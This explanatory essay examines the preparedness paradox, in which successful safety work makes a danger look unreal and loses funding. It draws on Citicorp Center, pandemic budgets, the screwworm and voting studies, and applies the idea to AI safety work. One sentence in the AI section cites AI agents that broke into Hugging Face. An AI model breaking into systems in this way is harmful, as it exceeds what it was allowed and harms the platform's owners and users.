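# How safety work can keep public support and funding after it succeeds

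## Why can successful safety work look unnecessary?

Safety work is any effort to prevent or reduce serious harm, such as inspecting bridges, vaccinating children, or testing software before release. When it succeeds, little or nothing happens. The people who paid for it see the cost but not the disaster it prevented, so some of them conclude that they were never in danger.

Citicorp Center, a 59-story tower in Manhattan, shows how little there may be to see when safety work succeeds. Its columns stand at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. In 1978, soon after the tower was finished, the chief engineer, William LeMessurier, went back to the wind-tunnel results because of a student's question. New York's building code had required engineers to consider only winds that hit a flat side of a building, according to NIST, the US government's standards laboratory. LeMessurier concluded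 that winds from the corners could overload the diagonal braces.

Penn State's *Citicorp Center* describes the repair. Crews reinforced 200 joints, forecasters reported on the weather three times a day, and 2,000 Red Cross workers stood by to help with an evacuation. The job took two months and cost $12 million. Crews worked secretly at night, while tenants used the building normally by day. On September 1, with the repairs unfinished, Hurricane Ella headed toward the city, then turned away. The public heard nothing about this until *The New Yorker* published the story in 1995.

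Nobody can observe what would have happened without safety work (the *counterfactual*), so somebody has to estimate it. Four decades after the Citicorp tower was repaired, an engineer with much better data could still question how much danger it had been in. Dat Duthinh (2020), in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp Building design wind loads*, found that the combinations of wind loads that caused the alarm are so rare that engineers do not need to plan for them. In *Blown away*, Duthinh also calculated that winds on the flat sides strain the tower more than the corner winds that prompted the repair. Neither result proves that the original joints would have held.

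In the *preparedness paradox*, effective preparation keeps the harm small, and people then take the small harm as proof that the preparation was unnecessary. Their evidence is a *quiet record*, meaning a period in which the feared harm did not visibly occur. Safety work can produce a quiet record, but so can luck or the absence of any real danger.

The phrase "preparedness paradox" is older than this meaning. In the record of a 1949 congressional hearing, General Omar Bradley uses it for the dilemma that a country can bankrupt itself by preparing for war, yet its army needs the money to do its job. In 2017 the consulting firm Roland Berger used it for a survey finding that aerospace executives felt ready for geopolitical changes, which they could do nothing about, but unready for changes in technology, which they could influence.

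The phrase came back with its present meaning during COVID-19. *The Paradox of Preparation*, a blog post from March 2020, collected nearly the same point from several people as the first shutdowns began. The journalist Chris Hayes had heard the phrase "paradox of preparation" from a doctor. The doctor said that to get ahead of an epidemic, a country has to do things that seem like overreactions at the time, as Japan did when it closed its schools with very few confirmed cases. James Hamblin, a doctor and journalist, said that if the shutdowns worked perfectly, people would look back on them as unnecessary. The epidemiologist Mari Armstrong-Hough said that nobody would ever know whether their own efforts had helped.

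So good preparation can look wasteful both before the danger arrives and after it fails to arrive. But this doesn't always happen. The same post points out that most people keep brushing their teeth after the dentist finds no cavities. Brushing costs almost nothing and everyone knows what it is for, whereas a national pandemic plan is expensive and hardly anyone outside the government could say what is in it.

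### Related terms

In 1981, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the *prevention paradox*, in which a preventive measure can do a great deal for a population while offering very little to each person who takes part. Seat belts save many lives across a country, yet almost every driver who wears one on a given day would have got home safely without it. During the pandemic, many writers used the term for a different idea, that successful prevention can look unnecessary.

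Many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Rose used Down's syndrome as an example. Mothers under 30 had a risk of about 0.7 per 1,000 births, compared with roughly 13 per 1,000 for mothers in their early forties. But the younger women had 78% of all babies, so they had about half of the cases.

Rose's paradox does not depend on anyone misjudging the danger. It would remain even if every citizen knew exactly how many lives the measure saved. *COVID-19*, a 2020 article on redesigning health policy, gives "Rose's prevention paradox" a modern example in which people undervalue the benefits of prevention because they are hidden, but this is the preparedness paradox. The mix-up is understandable, because Rose also remarked that preventive medicine earns few grateful patients when its success is a non-event.

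A *self-defeating prophecy* is a prediction that leads people to act in ways that make it false. In the Bible, Jonah tells Nineveh that it will fall, the people mend their ways, and the city survives. In April 2020, the philosopher Maarten Boudry's *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it* applied the idea to a forecast from Imperial College London. The forecast was that an unchecked epidemic would kill half a million people in Britain, and that even the best version of the government's milder strategy would lead to about 250,000 deaths. Within days the government moved to much stricter measures. Neil Ferguson, the lead author, then lowered his forecast, and sceptics said he had admitted he was wrong. Ferguson replied that he had lowered it because of the new measures. His estimate for an epidemic without controls had not changed.

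Boudry calls the sceptics' inference a fallacy, and on the logic he is right. A critic of the lockdown has to compare it with the deaths that would have occurred without one. But a lower death toll did not confirm the half million either. Boudry allows that the forecast could have rested on a faulty assumption, and once the government had acted, the actual deaths could not settle the matter. (COVID-19 went on to kill more than 200,000 people in Britain, so this prophecy defeated itself only in part.)

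A self-defeating prophecy concerns the prediction itself, while the preparedness paradox concerns what people conclude after the prediction fails. A forecast can therefore defeat itself without leading to the paradox if the public understands why it failed.

Economist Alex Tabarrok focuses on the person who gives the warning. In *The Prophet's Paradox*, a Marginal Revolution post excerpted from his 2025 paper on pandemic policy, he asks how much credit the captain of the Titanic would have received for avoiding the iceberg. The paradox is that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." One critic of the paper unintentionally illustrated this by citing the ozone warnings of the 1980s as an exaggeration without mentioning the treaty that cut the chemicals responsible. Tabarrok expects the damage to build up, because the better officials manage a threat,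 the more the public sees an overreaction and the less it trusts them when the next threat comes.

Tabarrok's argument goes further than the preparedness paradox because it ties the loss of credit to how widely people believed the warning. He supports it with examples and an argument about incentives, but does not measure the effect. The argument also applies only when people act on the warning and the action works. If a town believes a prophet's flood warning but builds a useless sea wall, the flood still comes and the prophet gets full credit for predicting it. Someone who convinces people of an imaginary danger can also point to the calm afterwards and claim that the warning prevented a disaster.

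In the abstract of his paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), Tabarrok blames the failures of pandemic policy on short-sighted voters, bureaucratic gridlock and fear of blame rather than on bad leaders. If he is right, a politician could understand why successful prevention looks unnecessary and still neglect it. Political scientists have tested the claim about voters, and their results need a separate discussion.

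### From a quiet record to a budget cut

Safety work can lose funding when little goes wrong, for two reasons. Some people decide that the danger was *never real*, or was much smaller than the experts claimed. Tabarrok's ozone critic reasoned this way, as did many people who later dismissed the Y2K computer repairs. Others accept that the danger was real, and may even be grateful for the work, but think the problem is *already solved*.

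The New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, especially cattle, is close to an example of the "already solved" route. The United States and its neighbours got rid of it by breeding, sterilizing and releasing enormous numbers of flies, so that wild females mated without producing young. Mexico was free of the fly by 1991, and by 2004 so was everything north of the Darién, the jungle between Panama and Colombia (The Cattle Range, 2026). A plant in Panama kept releasing sterile flies as a permanent barrier because the fly still lived in South America.

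In 2012 the United States and Mexico ended their joint screwworm programme after forty years, and a plant in southern Mexico that bred sterile flies closed. The screwworm crossed the Panama barrier in 2023, returned to Mexico by November 2024 and reached the United States by June 2026. By the end of that month, officials had confirmed 27 American cases, 26 of them in Texas. Texas Monthly's *A U.S.-Mexico Partnership Beat Screwworms. Why Are They Back?* (2026) suggests that the United States might have avoided a new campaign costing more than $1 billion if it had not abandoned the partnership.

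The 2012 decision to close the Mexican plant may not fully explain the screwworm's return. The plant in Panama replaced it and never stopped working, so the closure removed a second source of sterile flies but left the barrier in place. Some entomologists suspect that the barrier broke down because the strain of sterile flies failed, a problem decades in the making. They think better monitoring would probably have slowed the screwworm without stopping it. The case is decent evidence that governments wind down work on a problem they regard as solved, but weaker evidence that the closure brought the fly back.

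People are sometimes right to say that a problem is already solved. Countries ended routine smallpox vaccination after eradication, and smallpox did not return, because the virus no longer circulated anywhere. Whether safety work can stop depends on whether the source of the danger is gone or the work is still containing it.

The two routes also call for different replies. A person who thinks the danger was never real needs evidence that it existed. Someone who thinks screwworms are a thing of the past already believes the stories about how badly ranchers suffered, and needs to hear about the flies still in South America instead.

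Safety work can also lose funding without anyone deciding that the threat is imaginary or has been solved. Tabarrok (2020), in *Pandemic Trust Fund*, mentions pandemic hospitals that lost their funding before anyone had used them. He blames limited political attention, since rare events attract notice only when they happen.

### What a quiet decade is worth as evidence

For any set of assumptions, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives exactly how much a record without accidents should change someone's mind.

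Suppose that Ana and Ben both start with a 50% belief that some hazard is real. If it is real, it causes a visible disaster within a decade with probability 0.8 when nobody does any safety work, and with probability 0.1 when somebody does. If it is unreal, it never causes one. The safety work goes ahead, and the decade passes quietly. The rule weighs how strongly each possibility predicted the quiet:

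belief that the hazard is real = (0.5 × chance of quiet if real) ÷ (0.5 × chance of quiet if real + 0.5 × 1)

The final 1 is there because an unreal hazard guarantees a quiet decade.

Ana knows about the safety work and its effect. She puts the chance of a quiet decade, if the hazard is real, at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Her belief that the hazard is real hardly changes, becoming 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or 47%. Ben has not heard of the work, or thinks it useless. He puts the same chance at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so his belief falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or 17%.

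A third person, Chloe, has heard of the work and gives it an even chance of being as good as Ana thinks or as useless as Ben thinks. If the work continues and the quiet does too, with each decade independent of the others, their beliefs in the hazard go like this:

| | At the start | After 10 quiet years | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (knows that the work is effective) | 50% | 47% | 45% | 42% |
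| Chloe (unsure about the work) | 50% | 35% | 30% | 27% |
| Ben (unaware of the work, or thinks it useless) | 50% | 17% | 4% | 1% |

Ben may have made no mistake in his reasoning. He started with the same estimate as Ana, saw the same decade and applied the same formula, but he lacks good evidence about what the safety work does. That evidence would raise his estimate from 17% to 47%. The preparedness paradox need not be a cognitive bias, though it is often treated as one, and a lecture on biases would not help Ben.

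Ben would be right to insist on good evidence, because any agency will claim that its work is effective. If the work is useless, his estimate is more accurate than Ana's.

The quiet decade lowers Chloe's belief in the hazard, but it raises her belief that the work is effective from 50% to 61%, since quiet is more likely if the work is effective. An open-minded person should likewise become slightly more doubtful about the danger while gaining some confidence in the people guarding against it.

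A budget decision depends on how likely the hazard is to be real and how much the work would reduce the chance of disaster if it is. In this example, a decade of work reduces that chance by 70 percentage points if the hazard is real. At the start, when the hazard had a 50% chance of being real, the expected reduction was 35 points (0.5 × 0.7). Ana still expects a reduction of 33 points. Ben will expect only 12 if he learns what future work could do but not that the work was already going on during the quiet decade. If he thinks the work is useless, he will expect no reduction.

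The same arithmetic applies when people think the problem is already solved. Someone may be sure that the hazard was real but give even odds on whether it has gone for good or the work is still suppressing it. A decade is certain to be quiet if the hazard has gone, and has a 90% chance of being quiet if the work is suppressing it. After a quiet decade, this person should still put the chance that the hazard remains at 47%, so quiet years while the work continues are very poor evidence that the work can stop.

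All of this assumes a fairly frequent hazard. A probability of 0.8 per decade is about 15% a year, and many of the disasters people worry about most are far rarer. People can learn little about those from a short record without a disaster. If a disaster has the same probability *p* every year, and the years are independent, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

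Ten quiet years rule out only yearly rates above about 30% (the exact figure is 26%, as the approximation is rough for so few years). Thirty quiet years lower the bound to 10%, and three hundred lower it to 1%. Even with no safety work, a disaster that strikes once a century on average will leave any given decade quiet about 90% of the time.

This helps to show when the paradox is an error. Suppose the hazard, without safety work, causes a disaster with probability 0.08 per decade instead of 0.8. Ben still knows nothing about the work, but now his belief in the hazard should fall only from 50% to 48%. If it falls to 17% anyway, he is reading far too much into ten calm years, and his ignorance of the work does not excuse him. If a river used to flood every few years, someone who stops believing in the danger may not know about the levee. But it is a mistake to stop believing in a once-a-century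 earthquake after a decade without one, unless there is some other reason to.

### Why the problem arises in AI safety

AI safety work tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether they malfunction, pursue aims nobody intended, or help people who mean to do damage. One part is *alignment*, which Patel (2026) describes in *Paul Christiano* as making a superintelligence that does what people ask in the way they mean it. Other parts are testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring them in use, and protecting them from theft.

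The worst harms that safety work aims to prevent have never happened, so there is no past rate to compare against, and much of the prevention happens inside companies, where outsiders cannot see it. Some incidents have occurred. *Cyber attacks?* (Blanchette and Vaast, 2026) cites AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and calls for better oversight before the next serious failure. But the argument about extinction or loss of control is mostly about the future. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

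Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about such risks, and found that optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and what causes what, but rarely about current facts. Another calm year would do little to settle such a dispute. Even the 3/*n* rule gives too much reassurance here, because it assumes that the yearly danger stays the same, while AI systems become more capable every year.

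## Do money and attention fall after quiet years?

Governments tend to spend more on preventing disasters just after one has happened, and to cut back after some quiet years. The economist Heerma van Voss named this pattern in *The Prevention Cycle* (2023) and looked for it in three fields. Public attention usually fades. Funding also falls from its peak, but it sometimes settles far above where it started, and it is hard to find a case in which success clearly caused the fall.

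### How the prevention cycle works

Heerma van Voss starts by ranking all the measures a government could take to prevent some disaster, with the best value for money first. Each measure buys less safety for the money than the one before, so the government should stop when the next one would cost as much as it is worth.

Public opinion may limit which measures officials can choose. Some measures are so obviously worthwhile that the public insists on them, such as a laboratory that can test for new pathogens. Heerma van Voss calls these *obliged* policies. *Disallowed* policies look so wasteful that the public won't accept them, such as keeping spare hospital capacity in case of an epidemic. Officials can decide on the merits in the *policy space* between the two.

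Suppose the best level of spending on a city's flood defences is $60 million a year (these numbers are invented). The public insists on at least $20 million and tolerates at most $40 million, so a government that wants to spend the best amount spends $40 million. After a flood kills hundreds of people, the public demands at least $50 million and accepts up to $90 million. Even a government that cares little about floods then has to spend $50 million, and one that wants to look active may spend $90 million. Over the following years, memories fade, both limits fall, and spending returns to $40 million, although the river is as dangerous as before.

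If the best level had been $30 million all along, spending after the flood would have been too high, and the later cuts would have corrected it. A chart of spending would look the same whether the cuts were a correction or a mistake.

In this model, spending falls because people forget the last flood. They would forget it just as fast if the defences were useless but the weather stayed mild. Working defences affect spending only indirectly, by preventing floods that would have reminded people.

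### Counterterrorism, nuclear power and floods

The United States spent $16 billion on counterterrorism in 2001, before the September 11 attacks. Spending peaked at $260 billion in 2008 and had fallen to $175 billion by 2017. Heerma van Voss took these figures from *Counterterrorism Spending*, in which the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, tried to add up costs that the government does not track properly.

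Counterterrorism spending peaked in 2008, when emergency and war spending by the Pentagon, mainly for Iraq and Afghanistan, made up 73% of the total. That war spending fell by $106 billion between 2008 and 2017, while all other counterterrorism spending rose by $21 billion. The wars account for the entire decline, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Americans had forgotten 9/11.

Spending on homeland security, which includes airport screening and border control, is a better measure of prevention. It rose from $15.9 billion in 2001 to $74 billion in 2009, and was still $70.5 billion in 2017. After inflation, the 2017 figure is about a sixth below the peak and more than three times the 2001 level. Over those years jihadists killed about six people a year in the United States. The budget fell only a little during this long and fairly quiet period, and the Stimson group saw no sign that counterterrorism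 spending would keep falling.

Heerma van Voss finds a similar rise and fall in British spending on public order and safety, which peaked as a share of GDP in 2009 and declined until 2016. But British GDP shrank in 2009, which pushed the share up, and from 2010 a new government cut most departments' budgets to reduce the deficit. Police funding would probably have fallen whatever people remembered about terrorism.

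For nuclear power, the measure is the electricity countries gave up by switching off reactors. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its plants, and in May 2012 none was running. World nuclear output fell by more than 10% between 2010 and 2012, then took less than eight years to recover. The shutdown made electricity more expensive in Japan, where regional prices rose by an average of 37% over four years. Heerma van Voss cites an estimate that perhaps 4,500 people died of cold because of the higher prices. The modelled estimate of eventual cancer deaths from the accident is about 130.

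His conclusion that this cycle ran its full course as the memory of Fukushima faded is wrong for Japan, where only nine of the 54 reactors had restarted by the end of 2020, under stricter rules than before. The world total had recovered by then largely because China built new reactors. Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power after Fukushima and closed its last reactors in 2023.

Funding for flood prevention went through a much shorter cycle. Grants from the federal Pre-Disaster Mitigation programme, which helps American states prepare for natural hazards, hit a record in 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, and jumped again in 2016 and 2017, when hurricanes killed many people. Heerma van Voss attributes this largely to the rules. A president's disaster declaration releases the money, so grants rise after a disaster and drop the next year even if nobody has forgotten the danger. In 2018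 the grants equalled only about 1% of what the federal disaster agency could spend on response and recovery, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Costly mistakes*.

Public concern in New Orleans seems to have fallen even faster. In 2006, 30% of residents named flood prevention as one of the two main priorities for rebuilding. In 2008, only 2% of voters ranked preventive measures as their top concern. The change of question explains some of the drop, because it is harder to be the top concern than one of two priorities. By then the Army Corps of Engineers was rebuilding the levees in a project of about $14.5 billion, which the grant figures leave out. Some residents may have stopped worrying because they could see the work going on.

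### Why spending might fall

Some of the causes that Heerma van Voss proposes reflect badly on politics. Politicians want to be seen acting while a disaster is in the news, and lose interest when voters do. Every level of government shares the credit for prevention, whereas a politician who hands out relief can make rivals look slow. Elections come every few years, and the people whom a sea wall will save in 2060 have no lobby. Then there is the *availability bias*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which affects experts as well as the public. (Researchers dispute how much of this is the voters' fault. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports strong public support for prevention.)

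Other causes are benign. Flood-proofing a building costs less during repairs than as a separate job later. A government may also reasonably spend money to calm frightened people and stop once they are no longer afraid.

One benign cause is that people learn from quiet years as well as from disasters, since both are evidence about the size of a risk. Suppose a town has had one serious flood in 20 years and puts its risk at 1 in 20, or 5% a year. After ten more years without a flood, the estimate is 1 in 30, or 3.3%. A town that spends in proportion to the risk would then cut its flood budget by a third, even if everyone remembered the flood clearly. But two quiet years would lower the estimate only to 4.5%, so this kind of learning can't explain much of what happened to opinion in New Orleans.

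Heerma van Voss does not try to measure how much each cause contributes. He doubts that the benign causes explain everything, because the swings in spending cost so much that sensible governments would avoid them. This argument is weak, since governments can have good reasons for an expensive policy.

All three cases also share a statistical problem. A series chosen because it has a peak will fall afterwards. Where it ends up compared with the years before the disaster matters more.

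### Panic and neglect in pandemic funding

A 2017 World Bank report, which Think Global Health's *Avoiding Health Spending Panic and Neglect* quotes, called this cycle in public health "panic and neglect". Governments spend heavily on a serious outbreak, then stop paying for preparedness when news coverage fades.

The United States built much of its system for health emergencies after 9/11 and the anthrax letters of 2001. Two federal grant programmes support it, one for health departments and one for hospitals. Between the early 2000s and 2022, funding for the first fell 48% after inflation and funding for the second fell 61%, according to Truthout's *Underfunding Public Health Is a Decision to Let People Die*. Emergency money during COVID-19 did not bring either back to its earlier peak. This case fits the prevention cycle best of those here, although swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014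 interrupted the quiet years.

There was never much international funding for pandemic preparedness to cut. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, counted about $6.5 billion in total from donors between 1990 and 2021. The Independent Panel (2025), which reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, estimates that an additional $10–15 billion is needed.

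Total health aid to poorer countries rose much more during the pandemic, then fell below its pre-pandemic level. The table shows it alongside the counterterrorism figures. Only the health aid figures are adjusted for inflation.

| | Before | Peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| US counterterrorism, wars included | $16 billion (2001) | $260 billion (2008) | $175 billion (2017) |
| US homeland security only | $16 billion (2001) | $74 billion (2009) | $71 billion (2017) |
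| International health aid | about $50 billion (before COVID-19) | about $80 billion (2021) | $39 billion (2025) |

The 2025 figure is IHME's preliminary estimate, from Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing*. The fall had two separate parts. In CSIS's *The CommonHealth Live! on Financing Global Health in 2025*, a speaker presenting the IHME data called the drop from $80 billion back to $50 billion predictable, because COVID-19 funding shrank as the pandemic faded. Much of that money was for responding to the emergency, so donors had good reason to stop paying when it was over, and this part of the fall is not clear evidence of neglect. The further drop of about 22% came in 2025 alone, when several rich countries cut their aid sharply.

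Money can also become less useful without shrinking. In Radboud University's *Governments, beware*, Heerma van Voss describes later research showing that, after a crisis, countries give bodies such as the World Health Organization about as much as before but tie more of it to specific projects. This leaves less for general prevention.

In March 2025 the United States government announced that it would take back about $11.4 billion in COVID-era health grants, though courts blocked some of this. The White House then proposed to cut the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) by about half, reduce preparedness grants for health departments from $735 million to $350 million, and abolish the grants for hospitals. In February 2026 Congress rejected most of the cuts (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026, *Ready or Not*), keeping $735 million for health departments, $307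 million for hospitals and about $9.2 billion for the CDC. But the federal health department had already eliminated thousands of jobs, and keeping the funding does not quickly bring back experienced staff.

Fading memory is a poor explanation for these cuts. 2025 was not a quiet year. McKillop and colleagues count 2,285 measles cases, the most since 1991, along with a severe flu season and the first known American death from H5N1 bird flu. The White House's stated reasons were that the hospital programme was wasteful and that states should take over more of the work, according to Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful* (2025). Public health officials told reporters that some cuts felt like revenge for a heavy-handed pandemic response, according to Axios' *COVID's legacy* (2025), and that motive would depend on remembering the pandemic.

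Scott Harris, Alabama's state health officer, linked success to cuts more directly in an interview with Trust for America's Health (2025), a group that lobbies for public health funding. Harris said that a tuberculosis outbreak brings attention and money, and the health department gets it under control. Before long, people point out that "there isn't any tuberculosis" and ask why the programme still gets money. His account closely matches the preparedness paradox. Harris runs a department that depends on this money and he gave no figures, so his account is useful for understanding how success can lead to cuts, but not for judging how often it does.

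By July 2026, with Ebola spreading in Africa and a recent hantavirus outbreak in the news, US health agencies were asking for $53.5 billion over three years to prepare for emergencies. Flat funding would give them $20 billion, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*.

### How attention fades

Two older theories explain why attention comes and goes. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an *issue-attention cycle* with five stages. In the first, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which is also wildly optimistic about solving the problem. In the third, people learn what a solution would cost and that some of them benefit from the present arrangement. Drivers who dislike smog, for instance, still like having cars. In the fourth, interest declines as people grow discouraged,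 feel threatened or get bored, and another issue takes over. In the fifth, the problem gets only occasional attention.

In Downs's issue-attention cycle, problems lose public attention while still largely unsolved. His explanation doesn't involve success, so a drop in attention to a risk doesn't show that people think someone has dealt with it. He thought only some problems go through the cycle, mainly those that hurt a minority, persist because others profit from the cause, and are no longer exciting to watch.

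He expected some of the change to last, because the agencies and programmes that governments create in the excited stage usually survive. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66% higher after it than before. This is rough evidence, because they counted reorganisations instead of money, and closing an agency counted as activity. Still, it matches what happened to homeland security.

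The political scientist John Kingdon was more interested in how new policies get adopted. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes his three separate streams: problems that people have noticed, solutions that experts have ready, and the political mood. When they come together, a *policy window* opens briefly. A disaster can open one, but Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that this depends on whether the public already cares, how clear the causes are, and whether organised groups are ready to push for change.

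Signé describes a 2024 study which found that public discussion of AI on social media influenced what Congress paid attention to when the discussion was about the economy, but not when it was about ethics.

The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* summarizes Kingdon's theory, in which a policy window can close because the problem seems to have been fixed. But a closed window mostly stops new policies. Existing ones stay in place until somebody has the votes to remove them, which helps explain why a budget can last twenty years even when attention disappears in two.

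### Why airline safety kept its support

Testing whether success itself reduces support would require comparing similar places after the same disaster. For example, after a flood in two valleys, new levees might hold back high water every spring in one while the river stays low in the other. If success reduces support, support should fall faster in the valley with the levees. None of the cases above allows this comparison. The next best evidence is a field that kept its support despite a long good record.

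US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash between February 2009, when a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people, and January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington and killed 67. After the Buffalo crash, Congress required most new airline co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience instead of 250. Regional airlines complained for years that the rule made pilots scarce, and critics pointed out that both Colgan pilots had had more than 1,500 hours. Congress still kept the rule when it renewed the aviation law in 2024. So an expensive rule of disputed value survived a long quiet period, when the prevention cycle should have weakened it.

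The rule differs from pandemic preparedness in several ways. Airlines must meet it to fly, and they pass the cost on to passengers, so it needs no new money from Congress each year. Families of the Buffalo victims kept lobbying for it, as did the pilots' unions, whose members gain when pilots are scarce. Crashes abroad and investigators' reports on near misses at home keep reminding people of the danger, and many passengers are nervous anyway. Members of Congress fly often, so they share the danger, whereas the problems in Downs's cycle mostly hurt a minority.

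Aviation is only a partial counterexample. Regulators let Boeing do much of the certification work on its own 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The United States has also been short of air traffic controllers for years. Controller staffing depends on the federal budget, unlike the 1,500-hour rule.

Heerma van Voss gives Dutch water policy as an example of success. The Netherlands has not had a sea flood like the one that killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, yet it has kept paying for its dikes. Regional water boards, some of them dating from the Middle Ages, collect their own taxes, so much of the money for flood defence does not have to compete with spending on schools and hospitals.

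## Do voters reward prevention?

Dutch flood defences have their own tax, but few others do. Most depend on politicians who have to win elections, so it matters whether paying for prevention wins votes. In American presidential elections, spending on disaster relief apparently wins votes but spending on prevention doesn't. Yet when researchers ask Americans which of the two they prefer, most choose prevention. Probably a large part of the explanation is that few voters hear about the prevention that politicians pay for.

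### What election results show

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in the 3,141 counties of the United States, except those in Alaska, which does not report results by county. It covered the five elections from 1988 to 2004 and counted the money spent in the three years before each one. Relief spending included payments to farmers who had lost their crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

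Healy and Malhotra used *county fixed effects*, which in effect compare each county only with itself at other elections. Comparing different counties would be misleading. The Florida coast, for example, gets more hurricane money than Nebraska, but it also votes differently for reasons unrelated to hurricanes. They also used *year fixed effects*, which remove the influence of anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as a recession. With both, they could test whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when it received more disaster money than was usual for that county and that year.

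Voters rewarded relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, and each extra vote took an estimated $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had a slightly negative estimated effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These data were precise enough to rule out a large reward for preparedness spending, which is not true of every study that finds no significant effect. For the same increase from $1 to $10 per person, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 0.1.

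The result for relief is less certain, because this was not an experiment and fixed effects can't account for things that change within a county between elections. Presidents also send more relief to counties that supported them, about 1.8% more for each extra percentage point of the vote their party had won there. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, but if officials also favoured counties where the president's party was already gaining support, some of the extra votes would have come anyway. County totals also can't show whether the people who received the money were the ones who changed their votes.

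Relief doesn't always win votes, either. The federal government spent more than $94.8 billion on the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina, and the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters remembered the bungled response, which filled the news, better than the money that came later. *Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior?*, a study of floods in Croatia, found that relief spending made no difference to the incumbent's vote in the flooded areas.

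French voters also did not reward mayors for having a prevention plan for natural hazards. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied mayors who ran for re-election between 2008 and 2020 and found that a natural disaster reduced a mayor's chances. A prevention plan could reduce the harm to the town's finances, and voters did reward investment spending and lower debt, so a plan might still help a mayor indirectly.

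The French result is weaker evidence of voter ingratitude than it looks. The prefect, who represents the central government, draws up these plans, and they often restrict building. Residents who can't get permission to extend their houses have little reason to thank the mayor.

### The $15 estimate

Voters' indifference to preparedness matters because preparedness appears to be effective. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it saves about $15 in damage. Other writers on disaster policy often repeat this figure, so its source is worth examining.

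They first looked at how much damage counties suffered after spending on preparedness in the previous two election cycles. Spending 1% more went with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so that reduction comes to about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% more cost $6.7 million. Each extra dollar therefore went with $7.37 less damage in one cycle.

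Levees last longer than that. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the money could have earned 4% a year elsewhere and that preparedness loses 6% of its value each year. Over the four years between elections, they put these at 17% and 26%. Each cycle's saving is therefore worth about two-thirds as much as the one before it, because 1 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26) is about 0.68. Adding up all the future cycles gives:

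value of $1 of preparedness = $7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

The estimate is rough, since the statistical uncertainty in the 0.105 alone allows anything from about $3 to more than $25. It is also an average over past projects. Governments presumably pay for the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar should save less than earlier ones did, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge.

The effect is also hard to estimate because preparedness money tends to go to places that have just had a disaster. Damage there usually falls in the next cycle whatever anyone does, since few counties have two terrible cycles in a row. Adding controls for earlier damage and relief reduced the estimated effect from 0.134 to 0.106. Even so, the low end of the range is a good return, and relief spending had no detectable effect on later damage.

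Meanwhile the government was shifting its money toward relief. Before the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent one cent, or five cents counting grants to fire departments, which were mostly related to terrorism. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that the shift was partly a response to criticism of how the government treated victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

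### Why preparedness might earn no votes

Healy and Malhotra suggest five possible reasons and tested most of them, at least partly.

| Possible reason | How it would work | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefits | Relief often comes as a cheque, while a levee protects a whole town | Voters rewarded only the relief that went directly to individuals |
| Visibility | Relief gets into the news and preparedness doesn't | Bigger projects earned no reward either, but they had no data on news coverage |
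| Timing of credit | A project may prove its worth only after the president has left office | Projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no reward |
| Missing counterfactual | Nobody sees the damage that would have happened without the project | They did not test this directly |
| Short-sightedness | Relief helps people now and preparedness helps them later | Spending in the last year before the election had about the same effect as spending over three years |

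Healy and Malhotra conclude that timing and short-sightedness probably don't explain much of why voters don't reward prevention. Their tests can't really support that, because both varied when the government spent the money, whereas the theories are about when people benefit. A president may start and finish a levee within one term, or build it in the year before an election, but the flood it holds back may still be twenty years away.

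A project's size is also a poor measure of its visibility. A large drainage scheme can be nearly as obscure as a small one.

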